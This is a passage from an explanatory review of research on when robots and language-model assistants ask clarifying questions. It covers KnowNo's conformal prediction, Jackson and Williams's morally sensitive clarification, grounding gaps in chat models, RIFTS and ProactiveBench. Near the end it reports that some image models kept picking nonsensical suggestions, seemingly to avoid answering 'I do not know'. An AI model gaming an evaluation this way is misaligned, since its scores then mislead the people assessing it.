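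A question that doesn't show what went wrong can add an extra turn to the conversation. In one of the recordings, a man named George mentions spunyarn, and his listener asks, "Spunyarn?" George thinks the listener is checking the word and confirms it. The listener then has to ask, "What's spunyarn?" before George explains that it is like tarred rope. A robot that echoes an unfamiliar tool's name could be misunderstood in the same way.

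Purver and colleagues had no category for a listener who understands the sentence but can't see its purpose. Schlangen, in *Causes and Strategies for Requesting Clarification in Dialogue*, adds one, with the example of someone who hears "My mother is a lawyer" and asks whether it is a threat. Schlöder and Fernández (2015), in *Clarifying Intentions in Dialogue*, also separate recognising a purpose ("What do you want?") from accepting it ("Why should we do this?"). Of the 443 clarification requests they collected from meetings, 12% were about recognising the speaker's purpose and 17% about accepting it.

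A robot using Gervits's model never asks that last kind of question. Entropy depends only on how the objects differ, so the robot would ask the same question whether it had been told to steal a box or to clean it.

### When "which one?" sounds like "yes"

Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, object to this way of asking. Suppose a person tells a robot to punch Sean, and the robot asks which Sean. The robot may have a rule against violence that would stop it later, but its question has already implied that it would punch one of them. Even if it then refuses to punch Sean Bailey, it may still seem willing to punch Sean McColl. Jackson and Williams draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers ask only for information that matters to the conversation. A robot that would refuse either way has no use for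 the answer, so when it asks, the listener concludes that it might obey.

To test this, they showed 58 people videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, in a laboratory. The first video established that one of the computers was running an experiment. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, and how permissible they thought the robot would consider it. In the second video, a man told Pepper either to inspect "the computer" or to knock it over, and Pepper asked whether he meant the one on the left or the right. Participants then gave both ratings again.

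Both ratings rose more among participants who saw the "knock over" version than in the other group, by about one standard deviation. The Bayes factors (how many times more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none) were 331 for the robot's supposed view and 310 for the participants' own. The rise in participants' own ratings is more troubling, since it suggests that the exchange changed what they thought acceptable.

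However, the two groups heard different requests as well as different questions. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the man's order alone, or hearing the idea repeatedly, might have made the act seem more acceptable. Viewers may also have decided that the computers weren't important.

A later experiment removes the first of these problems. Jackson and Williams (2022), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, had 80 people watch a man ask Pepper to steal "the cash box" when there were two. Everyone heard the same request. In one version Pepper asked whether he meant the green box or the red one, and in the other it said it could steal neither because stealing was forbidden. Participants who heard the question were much more likely to think the robot considered the theft permissible (a Bayes factor of about 12,900). They also rated the theft as more permissible themselves,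 but the evidence for this was weaker (a Bayes factor of 18.7).

Asking "which one?" therefore probably misrepresents a robot that would refuse. The claim that the question weakens people's own morals needs more support. Participants gave no ratings before the video, so the gap could exist because the refusal strengthened the norm against stealing, rather than because the question weakened it. The video with the question also ended before the robot would have refused. Both experiments measured opinions about a filmed scene, and neither showed that anyone behaved worse afterwards.

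### Judging each reading before asking

The remedy that Jackson and Williams propose is to check every reading before the robot says anything. Their program takes the list of possible readings and simulates each one in a copy of the robot's knowledge of the world. A reading fails if it involves a forbidden action or result, or if the robot can't carry it out. What the robot says depends on how many readings survive:

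- If none survives, it explains why it can't do any of them.
- If one survives, it says that it assumes this is what the person meant, and starts.
- If several survive, it asks the person to choose among those only.

In their demonstration, the robot may fetch things, except for a fragile vase, but must never destroy them. When there are two notebooks and it is told to get "the notebook", it asks which one. If it is told to destroy "the notebook", it refuses to destroy either one. If it is told to get "the vase", it says that the fragile vase is off limits and that it assumes the plastic one is meant, then goes to get it.

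The vase case is debatable because the check removes the fragile vase from the robot's options without making it any less likely that the person meant that vase. If both options were equally likely at the start, the robot will fetch the wrong one half the time. Jackson and Williams still have the robot start at once, because it has already checked that the action is permitted and waiting for an answer would probably slow it down and burden people acting in good faith. They suggest waiting for confirmation where a wrong assumption could have serious consequences. They also concede that the assumption that the person meant the permitted reading looks weaker when dozens of readings are forbidden and only one is allowed.

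Checking every reading also becomes impractical when there are too many. "Take the thing to the place" could have thousands of readings in a cluttered building. Jackson and Williams suggest that the robot could check two or three of the most likely readings and offer those, or say which words it didn't understand. The check can only catch what somebody has told the robot is forbidden. If nobody had listed knocking over computers, the robot would still ask whether to knock over the one on the left first.

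## KnowNo, a robot planner that asks when several actions remain plausible

Jackson and Williams's robot could check each reading of an instruction because its designers had written down the objects, actions and rules. A language model can suggest actions for a far wider range of instructions, but it gives the robot less reason to ask. Rosie asks when a search of its memory finds nothing, whereas a language model nearly always produces a plausible action, even when it has no basis for preferring that one.

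Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) therefore needed a different trigger in *Robots That Ask For Help*. In their method, KnowNo (from "know when you don't know"), a language model proposes several actions, and the robot asks the user for help unless exactly one remains plausible. Their main example is a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter. Choosing the metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire.

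The user and the robot are in the same kitchen, but the language model receives only text. An object detector names what is on the counter, and the program adds those names to the prompt with the instruction. If the detector reported "a bowl" twice, the prompt would not show that one was metal.

### Turning a plan into a multiple-choice question

The program first gives the model a few worked examples and prompts it to generate four different next actions, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave or putting the metal one in. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order. It then prompts the model to answer with the single letter of the correct option. Language models compute a probability for each possible next token, so the program can read off the probability of each letter.

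Ren and colleagues score letters instead of whole sentences because a sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so long sentences score lower than short ones that describe equally sensible actions. In a simulated test with vague quantities ("a few blocks"), the robot asked for help in every trial when they scored whole sentences and in 79% of trials when they scored letters.

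The robot still can't rely on the probabilities alone, because a model may assign 0.9 to answers that are right only 60% of the time. KnowNo handles this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's performance on solved examples to decide which answers to keep. It ensures that the right answer is among those kept at least as often as the user requires.

### Deriving the cut-off

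The researchers first collect N calibration tasks and label the correct option in each. For every task they compute a score:

s = 1 − (the probability the model gave to the correct option)

A high score means that the model thought the correct option unlikely. Now suppose a new task comes from the same source as the calibration tasks, and all of them are independent of one another. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score is therefore at least k/(N + 1). If the user tolerates an error rate of ε, this chance has to be at least 1 − ε, so the smallest k that works is:

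k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. Call the k-th smallest calibration score q. The robot doesn't know which option is correct in the new task, so it keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. The correct option is among them whenever the new task's score is no larger than q, which gives the coverage guarantee:

P(the correct option survives) ≥ 1 − ε

With 19 calibration tasks and a tolerated error of 10%, for example, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.72, KnowNo keeps options with a probability of at least 0.28. The table applies this cut-off to illustrative probabilities, with four options for simplicity.

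| Probabilities of the options | Options that survive | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.35, 0.15, 0.05 | 2 | Asks |
| 0.80, 0.12, 0.05, 0.03 | 1 | Acts |
| 0.50, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 | 1 | Acts |
| 0.66, 0.30, 0.03, 0.01 | 2 | Asks |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | Calls for help with no options to offer |

The robot acts in the third row, where its most likely option has a probability of 0.50, but asks in the fourth, where that probability is 0.66, because KnowNo sets no minimum confidence for acting. It discards each option below the cut-off, and in the third row this removes all the other options, although together they are as likely as the one that remains. If the remaining option turns out to be wrong, the mistake counts towards the tolerated 10%.

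The coverage guarantee also applies to task completion if the person always picks the right option when it is offered and the robot can carry out whichever option is chosen. The robot then fails only when the correct option is not among those that remain.

The guarantee also averages over all possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can do worse. With 19 calibration tasks and a 10% tolerance, there is about an 8% chance that the cut-off will keep the correct option in fewer than 80% of new tasks. Ren and colleagues use 400 tasks and a somewhat stricter cut-off to be 99% sure that their particular set achieves the target. Labelling took them about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

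Longer tasks need an extra argument because each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps are not independent. KnowNo treats the whole sequence as one example and scores it by the lowest probability the model gave any correct action. If the correct actions had probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.35, the sequence scores 0.35. A cut-off that keeps the correct action at the lowest-scoring step also keeps it at all the others, so the guarantee applies to the whole task.

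### Success rates and requests for help

A robot could meet almost any target by asking about everything, so the experiments also measured how often it asked. The most informative comparison is with Simple Set, which uses the same probabilities without calibrating them. It adds options, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability passes a chosen level.

In simulation, a robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls around a table. The instructions were vague about the object ("the receptacle"), the number ("a few blocks") or the position ("next to the green bowl"). With a target success rate of 85% and 200 trials for each method and type of vagueness, KnowNo stayed closest to the target overall. It asked for help in 18% of trials with a vague object, 69% with a vague position and 79% with a vague number. Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo reduced requests for help by 10%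 to 24% compared with the other methods. A much cruder method, in which the model labelled its own plan "Certain" or "Uncertain", also did well at some success levels, but it did not let the user set the error rate.

The researchers then tested two real robots, both using Google's PaLM 2 model. One sorted toy food onto two plates according to a person's tastes, after learning only some of them. The other worked in an office kitchen, with instructions that ranged from clear requests for a Coke to the ambiguous one about the bowl. For a fair comparison, they tuned Simple Set in simulation until it planned correctly as often as KnowNo.

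| Test and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food, never asking | 41% | 38% | none |
| Office kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Office kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Office kitchen, never asking | 62% | 51% | none |

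KnowNo cut requests for help by 14 percentage points in both tests while succeeding about as often. The larger gain came from asking for help at all. The robot still relied heavily on help, asking at least once in 92% of the sorting trials, though the researchers had chosen instructions that made questions necessary.

In the kitchen, the robot completed 76% of tasks, short of the 85% target, because it successfully carried out its chosen action only about 86% of the time. Multiplying the 87% plan success rate by 86% gives 75%, close to the observed rate. The guarantee covers the plan but not failures in carrying it out, such as dropping the bowl on the way to the microwave.

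Conformal prediction doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. Ren and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E over A and B whatever the options were. Calibration compensated for this bias by setting a more cautious cut-off, so GPT-3.5 still reached 87% correct plans but needed help with 86% of the tasks. As long as the calibration tasks are representative, poor probabilities therefore lead to more questions for the user rather than more wrong plans.

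### Mistakes that the guarantee allows

The success rate is an average over many tasks and does not apply to any single task. In one kitchen trial, the user told the robot to put the soda in the drawer, but there were two drawers. Only the top drawer passed the cut-off, so the robot chose it without asking. The user did mean the top one, but the researchers had made both drawers equally likely to be the one meant, and they attribute the choice to the model's bias.

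Suppose that a tenth of all instructions concern these drawers and the robot always chooses the top one. It will be wrong in half of those cases, or 5% of all tasks, which is well within a 15% tolerance. The robot could therefore meet its target without ever asking about a drawer, even though it would be wrong every time for a user who always wanted the middle one.

KnowNo also counts every failure equally. Putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts no more against the tolerance than choosing the wrong soda, whereas the ask-or-act rule would require more confidence before the dangerous action. The user could calibrate dangerous tasks separately with a lower tolerance, but this takes more examples. A tolerance of 1% requires at least 99 calibration tasks of that kind, because with fewer the formula gives a k larger than N.

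The guarantee also depends on new tasks resembling the calibration tasks. Ren and colleagues generated the calibration tasks from lists of objects and instructions. They suggest that a household robot could collect its own calibration examples by having people state what they meant. But if a guest then gave much vaguer instructions, the old cut-off might discard the correct action too often, and nobody could tell from the 85% target how much worse the robot had become.

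The right action may also be missing from the model's list. The fifth option, "an option not listed here", gives partial protection. If it is correct and remains alongside another option, the robot asks and the person can supply the missing action. But if the model gives a wrong action a high probability and the fifth option a low one, the fifth option is dropped and the robot takes the wrong action. The tolerated error rate covers these mistakes as long as they are about as common in use as in calibration.

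### CLARA and commands the robot cannot carry out

Choosing between options doesn't help if the robot can't perform any of them. *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) sorts commands into clear, ambiguous and infeasible ones. In one example, a user says, "he looks tired, can you help him?" in a room with a coffee machine. A cooking robot can make coffee, a cleaning robot can do nothing useful, and a massage robot might need to ask for more information.

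CLARA runs the language model 15 times, varying the worked examples and the order of the objects, and measures how much the proposed actions vary. If the user says "pick a block" and the model chooses the yellow, red and blue blocks on different runs, the command is probably unclear. CLARA then prompts the model to judge whether the robot can do the task. If it can't, CLARA treats the command as infeasible. If it can, the model explains why the command is unclear and writes a question for the user.

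Park and colleagues set CLARA's threshold so that 80% of a sample of clear commands fall below it. This limits how often CLARA treats clear commands as uncertain, whereas KnowNo's cut-off limits mistakes. CLARA has no corresponding limit on how often it treats ambiguous commands as clear. In one failure, a cooking robot told to "cook something delicious for me" chose bacon and bread without asking.

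On the researchers' own collection of commands, CLARA chose the right category 71% of the time with the best of three models, while the better of two alternatives reached 53%. It had trouble with infeasible commands that contained familiar words. For example, a cooking robot accepted "clean the kitchen after cooking a meal with bacon and banana" as feasible. CLARA also asks the user for help when the robot hasn't yet seen an object and should look for it instead.

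### Testing the confidence scores

The models behind KnowNo and CLARA are now several generations old, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well a current robot would perform. Later work tests the models' probabilities and tries to improve them. *LBAP* (2024), an early attempt, adjusts the model's confidence in each action according to whether it is feasible. One version checks whether the objects named in the action are in the room, and another asks the model whether the action is possible and safe.

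*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) compiled 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks and used 800 examples from them to test KnowNo alongside a version of this feasibility method and three other approaches. The two instructions in each pair differ in a detail. For example, one says to pour the coffee into "a ceramic mug" and the other says "a mug" when there is also a glass one. A robot should ask about the second instruction but not the first. The robots typically either always asked or never did, and they usually kept a similar number of options for both instructions in a pair.

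This result is consistent with the coverage guarantee, which doesn't ensure that questions will fall on ambiguous instructions. If a model gives its top option a score of 0.99 whether or not the instruction is clear, no cut-off can separate clear instructions from ambiguous ones. A high cut-off keeps only the top option, and a very low one keeps nearly every option. Ivanova and colleagues found that the models, especially the GPT ones, usually gave their top option a much higher score than the rest. The simple "Certain/Uncertain" label produced more accurate sets of options than conformal prediction in most cases.

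They also repeated KnowNo's kitchen experiment on its original 300 tasks, using GPT-3.5, and got a 79% success rate with requests for help in 80% of tasks, in line with the 2023 results. KnowNo's method therefore seems reproducible on short instructions with three or four objects, but seems to do much worse with longer plans and more objects. The newest models in the comparison were GPT-4 and a small version of Llama 3, so a current model might separate the pairs better.

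Ivanova and colleagues also disagree with Ren and colleagues about when a robot should ask. They think it should always ask about personal preferences, such as which mug to use, but should mostly resolve questions of safety and common knowledge itself. For example, a robot told to microwave food on "a plate" should pick any microwave-safe one. By that standard, KnowNo's robot shouldn't need to ask which bowl to put in the microwave if it knows that one is metal. But they consider an obvious question more forgivable when it concerns safety, and here a wrong guess could start a fire.

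Two other papers try to reduce questions by improving the scores. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) compares how well different scores predict success on kitchen tasks defined as in KnowNo. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect ordering, was 0.43 for one of the paper's proposed scores and 0.34 for KnowNo's. The higher-scoring method still leaves many confident failures. *CoFineLLM* (2025) instead trains the planning model so that conformal prediction leaves fewer options, and reports fewer requests for help than its baselines. Ren and colleagues had tried training GPT-3 further in 2023, but it overfitted even with thousands of examples.

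### Asking for words or for a demonstration

KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out any plan. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) tries to remove that assumption by using options that describe movements the robot can attempt. The robot's controller, trained on human demonstrations, proposes ten candidate movements, and a learned simulator predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, describes the outcomes in words. The program then merges duplicates, adds "none of the above", and uses conformal prediction to select which options to keep.

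If only one movement remains, the robot performs it. If several options remain, it asks a question in words. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take the controls and correct the movement, then trains on the correction. This way, the user doesn't have to answer questions about preferences when the problem is that the robot can't fit a block into a hole.

Overconfidence is a problem here too. Suppose the user says to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", and all ten candidate movements use the right-hand hole. A model given only these outcomes strongly favours the right-hand hole, without accounting for the possibility that the user is left-handed. Yuan and colleagues have the model first list what the user might mean, estimate how likely each meaning is, and then evaluate the outcomes under each one. This moves some of the probability to "none of the above".

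They also calibrate differently, which matters for the soda and the drawer. When an instruction has several suitable outcomes, their cut-off has to keep all of them at the chosen rate, whereas KnowNo's version for tasks with several acceptable answers has to keep only one. The stricter requirement discourages the robot from choosing an option without asking, but should lead to more questions when the user doesn't mind which option it chooses.

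In tests on a real arm, the robot put a cup in one of two bins or inserted a block into one of two holes. On ambiguous instructions, calibration and questions raised the success rate by 15 percentage points over a similar system without them, or about three more successes in 20 trials. People also intervened less. In the cup task, they controlled the robot for 6% of time steps on average, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will and 16% when disagreement among several controllers triggered requests for help. The 6% includes each clarifying question as a single step, which may understate the effort of answering.

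The last of these methods did badly because variation in movement is a poor sign of failure. A robot can successfully grasp a cup in many ways. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a consistent result for models that turn images and instructions directly into movements. Its robot decides whether to act or ask using an uncertainty score from a separate trained predictor. Using this score gave a better balance between success and requests for help than using one based on the spread of the model's possible movements.

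All these guarantees depend on the person answering correctly when asked. If people chose the wrong option 5% of the time, a robot that asked in 67% of tasks, as KnowNo did in the kitchen, could fail in about three more tasks out of every hundred. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) criticises KnowNo for assuming correct answers and for ignoring how easy its questions are to answer. For robots that search for objects, it proposes choosing questions by how much they narrow the search and how easily people can answer them, a factor that Gervits and colleagues' entropy model left out.

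## Conversation without a shared scene

A person teaching a robot in the same room needs few words, because they can point at a bowl, see the robot reach for the wrong one, and say "no, the other one" before it touches anything. An office manager who types "delete the old backups" can't point to the files or watch the agent work. She has to describe the files she means, and the agent has to say what it is about to delete, because if it reports only afterwards, the files will already be gone.

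The word "grounding" has two meanings here. Physical grounding ties words to what a system perceives, as when Rosie learned "red" from red blocks. Conversational grounding, in Clark and Brennan's sense, is checking that two parties understand each other. Either can exist without the other. Two people on the telephone can check that they mean the same house when neither can see it, and a program that correctly labels every bowl in a camera image may never check which bowl the user wants.

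### What a chat window takes away

Clark and Brennan list eight properties that a medium of communication can have. The last column of the table shows which of them a typed chat with a language model has.

| Property | What it means | Face to face | Typed chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence | Both are in the same surroundings | Yes | No |
| Visibility | They can see each other | Yes | No |
| Audibility | They can hear each other | Yes | No |
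| Cotemporality | A message arrives as the sender produces it | Yes | Partly, since the user's message arrives only when complete |
| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | Yes | No |
| Sequentiality | Turns stay in order | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewability | The recipient can go back over a message | No | Yes |
| Revisability | The sender can edit a message before sending it | No | Yes |

The losses matter because a speaker looks for signs of understanding, such as the listener's attention, a nod or a next turn that fits. In a chat, the speaker can't see the listener's attention, and a nod becomes a separate message that holds up the task. The speaker has to rely on the next turn, which can reveal a misunderstanding quickly if it is short. In another of Clark and Brennan's Marx Brothers examples, Miss Dimple asks Chico where she can get a hold of him, and he replies that he is very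 ticklish. She sees the problem at once and asks where he lives. A language model's next turn may be several paragraphs long, or a finished set of actions, so the user discovers the misreading later and has more to undo.

A speaker in the same room can also give a difficult instruction in parts and check that the listener has understood each one. A chat user can try this, but the model will usually give a full reply to every part. Chat does have the advantage that either side can go back to earlier messages.

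Experiments with people give some idea of how much a shared view helps. *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks* (Gergle, Kraut and Fussell, 2013) studied pairs working together on a physical task. Pairs finished 30% to 40% faster when both people could see the workspace, and the view helped most when the objects were hard to describe. Even a short delay in the image removed much of the benefit. When the person giving instructions couldn't see the workspace, the person receiving them talked more, presumably because it was easier for the receiver to report what was happening than for the instructor to keep asking.

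People in different places can still share a view. *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology* (2004) gives the example of distant colleagues who look at the same document on linked screens. The designers of such a system still have to choose what it transmits, from what angle, in how much detail and how often. A code repository that a user and an agent can both open is a similar partial substitute for a shared scene.

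### A builder in a block world

The IGLU contests used a case of this kind, set in a world like the video game Minecraft, where players build with coloured cubes. The contests started from 509 chat conversations in which an "architect" knows the target structure and a "builder" has to build it. The architect can watch the builder place blocks, but the builder can't see the architect. The architect can therefore see a wrong move, as at Rosie's table, but has to correct it in words.

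Kiseleva, Li and colleagues (2022) added 47 games of their own in *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment*. Of the 871 messages in these games, 126 (about one in seven) were clarifying questions. The share among the builders' own messages was presumably higher, since architects wrote many of the rest. But the 2021 contest tested only builders that could not ask questions, because the organisers thought it would be too difficult to include ones that could.

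*IGLU 2022* (Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues, 2022) set out the plan for the next contest, which focused mainly on questions. A model receives an instruction and a partly built structure, decides whether the instruction is sufficient and, if not, writes a question. The organisers collected examples faster by no longer pairing an architect with a builder. One player added to a structure however they liked, then wrote instructions for somebody else to repeat the work. Other players later read the instructions and either followed them or wrote a question. However, the first player no longer saw anyone misread the instructions.

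The automatic scoring also didn't measure whether questions helped. It compared the decision to ask with what human players had decided, and the wording with what they had written. Useful questions could therefore score badly because of unusual wording, while familiar-sounding ones could score well without helping anybody build. The organisers planned a final evaluation with people, which could have caught this. Building was a separate task. The organisers' example builder completed only 25% of structures even when it received the target as a grid of blocks and had no language to interpret, so it would often have failed even with a good answer to a question.

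### Should a drawing program ask when people ask?

Judging a model's questions against human ones assumes that people ask at the right moments. Testoni and Fernández (2024), in *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, tested this assumption on CoDraw, a collection of about 10,000 typed conversations between pairs of people. One player, the Teller, describes a clip-art scene. The other, the Drawer, tries to recreate it by placing pictures from a gallery of 58 on a canvas and choosing the size, position and direction of each. The players asked their questions during the game, whereas annotators added many of the questions in the extended Minecraft data afterwards.

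Testoni and Fernández used a neural network as the Drawer. For each picture it adds, the network assigns probabilities to small, medium and large, and the entropy of these probabilities measures its uncertainty about the size. They measured uncertainty about the choice of picture, its direction and its position in similar ways. They then tested whether the four measures could predict when human Drawers had asked a question. The average precision (a score for how well a ranking puts the true cases first) was 0.188, compared with 0.142 for random guessing.

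This is partly because people were inconsistent. In 2,274 conversations, the Teller's first message named a picture without giving its size. The human Drawer replied with a question 23% of the time, and 27% of those questions were about size, so about one Drawer in sixteen asked for the size. When the location was missing, about one in four asked for it. Some Drawers may have been willing to guess, and others may have expected the Teller to give the missing detail later.

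Testoni and Fernández then let the network ask, "What size is the ___?" A program answered correctly from the original scene. They compared several ways of deciding when to ask.

| When the network asks | Sizes correct | Similarity to the original scene (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 76.9% | 3.31 |
| Where the human player asked about size | 77.3% | 3.31 |
| Where a model trained on human questions predicts one | 80.1% | 3.34 |
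| When entropy exceeds 1.1 | 82.4% | 3.36 |
| When entropy exceeds 0.3 | 87.3% | 3.40 |

Some of the advantage in the last row comes from asking more often. At a threshold of 0.3, the network asks even when it is more than 90% sure of the size, averaging about 3.5 questions per conversation. The 1.1 threshold allows a fairer comparison. There, the network asked about one question per conversation, while the model trained on human questions asked up to 1.5 on average and got fewer sizes right. At equal numbers of questions, that model's choice of when to ask was hardly better than random.

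The experiment covered one attribute, with perfect answers and a small network, so it is weak evidence of how much a modern assistant would gain. But the reason for the result should apply to modern assistants too. People ask about what they themselves don't understand, and a program may be unsure about something else. This weakens any test that judges a model by whether it asks where a human asked.

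### Grounding acts in typed conversation

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) ran one such test on 100 conversations from each of three collections: online emotional support, chatroom English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message in that role, so they could compare its message with the one the person had written.

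GPT-4 coded the messages for three grounding acts. A clarification tries to clear up something already said. A follow-up asks for more on the same subject, which implies that the listener has understood so far. An acknowledgement counted only if the message did nothing else. Shaikh and colleagues suggest telling the two kinds of question apart by putting "O.K." in front, which sounds odd before a clarification ("O.K. Do you mean the blue one?") but not before a follow-up ("O.K. How did it go?"). A follow-up that asks for missing information would still be a clarifying question in the broader sense used so far. Two of the researchers coded a sample by hand, and GPT-4 matched their labels well (an F1 score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect).

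| Share of messages, people / GPT-3.5 | Follow-ups | Acknowledgements | Clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9% / 10.8% | 12.9% / 1.1% | 3.1% / 0% |
| English lessons | 12.0% / 11.6% | 16.6% / 5.7% | 3.8% / 0.6% |
| Persuasion | 8.2% / 1.7% | 6.1% / 1.8% | 0.3% / 0% |

Shaikh and colleagues report that the model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act, but the nine drops in their table average about 73%. The drops vary a lot. For example, GPT-3.5 asked nearly as many follow-ups as the human teachers did.

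The people in these conversations were also typing without a shared scene, and they made up for it with questions and acknowledgements, which GPT-3.5 mostly left out. The lack of a shared scene makes these checks more necessary, but it can't explain why the model made so few.

The model also rarely used a grounding act where the person did. Shaikh and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa averaged 0.11 for follow-ups and almost zero for clarifications. In the emotional support conversations, people agreed with one another at about 0.38, so ordinary human variation accounts for much of the shortfall from 1, as in CoDraw.

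### The effect of preference training

To find a cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages common for chat models. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In the second, preference training, it learns to favour answers that a judge preferred over ones the judge rejected. They saved ten versions of the model during each stage and repeated the emotional support test on each version.

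Agreement with the human supporters showed no trend during the first stage. During the second, it fell as training continued, with correlations of −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifications. A likely reason is that questions appeared in 18.35% of the rejected answers in the preference data but only 13.77% of the preferred ones. A judge who sees a single reply will tend to favour one that answers immediately, even if a question would have led to a better answer two turns later.

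The evidence that preference training worsens the timing of grounding acts is stronger than the evidence that it reduces their number. For Mistral, preference training cut follow-ups from 20.0% to 16.0% of messages, but acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1%, and clarifications stayed below 1%. A second family of models used fewer grounding acts after training on human preferences. All these tests concerned emotional support, where questions are especially common.

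A simple instruction to ask more didn't solve the problem. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to clarify when necessary and to use follow-ups, its rate of follow-ups rose from 10.8% to 42.3%, about 1.5 times the rate of the human supporters. Clarifications rose from zero to 1.2%, but the increase did not improve their agreement with people.

### Questions and repairs in real chats

Simulated turns can't show what happens to a user whose assistant doesn't check. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) therefore examined 55,344 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models, and 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison, they used 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, in which one crowd worker played the assistant and another the user. They used GPT-4o-mini to label the turns.

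They found that users clarified three times as often as the models did and asked roughly sixteen times as many follow-up questions. In both ratios, the people and the models have different roles, and a user who receives a long answer has plenty to ask about. MultiWOZ allows a comparison between assistants.

| Share of turns | Model assistants | Human assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
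| Assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User restates the request | 5% | 4% |

The human assistants clarified no more often than the models, but users corrected the models six times as often, which suggests that the models needed to clarify more. In WildChat, 10.7% of sessions were also new attempts at a request from the previous half hour. But Shaikh and colleagues warn that direct comparison is difficult because the tasks in MultiWOZ differed from those in the other logs. The clarification rates are also rough, because GPT-4o-mini scored 0.67 on this category in a check against human coding that included only seven clarifications.

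Misunderstandings also tended to persist. In WildChat, 12% of users' first replies to the assistant tried to fix a misunderstanding. After a reply that did so, the user's next reply had a 30% chance of doing the same. Early failures may cause later ones, or some requests may be hard throughout.

Shaikh and colleagues used these patterns to build a test called RIFTS. They trained a small model to predict, from the opening request alone, whether the user would later correct the assistant, ask for more, seek clarification, or do none of these. They then selected 1,740 requests for which the prediction was confident and correct. An assistant passes if it asks a suitable question where they expect trouble and answers directly where they don't. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed on 96% of the requests that needed no question but on only about 2% of those that needed one.

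The second figure is harsh because a predictor determines which prompts need a question. "I need to remove a heart" plainly does, since the user could mean a symbol in a document or an organ. But RIFTS also counts "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing a question, though an assistant could reasonably answer with a list of causes. The predictor is only moderately accurate, scoring 0.61 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Using a similar predictor to decide when Llama 3.1 8B should ask raised the model's overall score to 54%, but this partly reflects agreement between two predictors trained in the same way.

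### Would a camera solve the problem?

A camera could help a text-only assistant see what the user sees, but an image may still leave out what the assistant needs. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that can process images ask for help when this happens. In one of its seven types of task, blocks hide an object that the model has to name. The model can't move the blocks, but it can suggest that the user do so.

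The model chooses from four possible names, "I do not know", and suggestions such as moving the blocks to the left. If it picks a suggestion, it receives an image taken after the change and chooses again. A wrong name or "I do not know" ends the attempt as a failure. De Min and colleagues removed examples that the models often guessed correctly from the first image.

The 22 models correctly named an object in plain view 98.3% of the time on average, but succeeded 8.2% of the time when they had to ask for the blocks to be moved. Across all seven types of task, average accuracy was 79.8% with a clear image and more than 60 percentage points lower without one. The models had the physical grounding to recognise the objects, but they mostly failed to request the image that would have let them use it.

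The 8.2% success rate is lower than the 25% expected from picking one of the four names at random, because "I do not know" counts as a failure. An honest refusal is safer than a wrong name, so the failure rate overstates how often the models misled anyone. The 8.2% is also an average, and fifteen of the 22 models, including GPT-5.2, never succeeded on a hidden object. Some small models did much better than larger ones.

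A control experiment shows why the small models' scores are misleading. De Min and colleagues replaced the useful suggestions with nonsensical ones, such as "rewind the video" for a sketch, and reported results for six models. Three models that had rarely made suggestions before now chose them 60% to 90% less often. The other three, which had made suggestions readily, kept choosing them, and LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna's rate rose from 37% to 49%. These three seem to have been avoiding "I do not know" rather than working out what would help.

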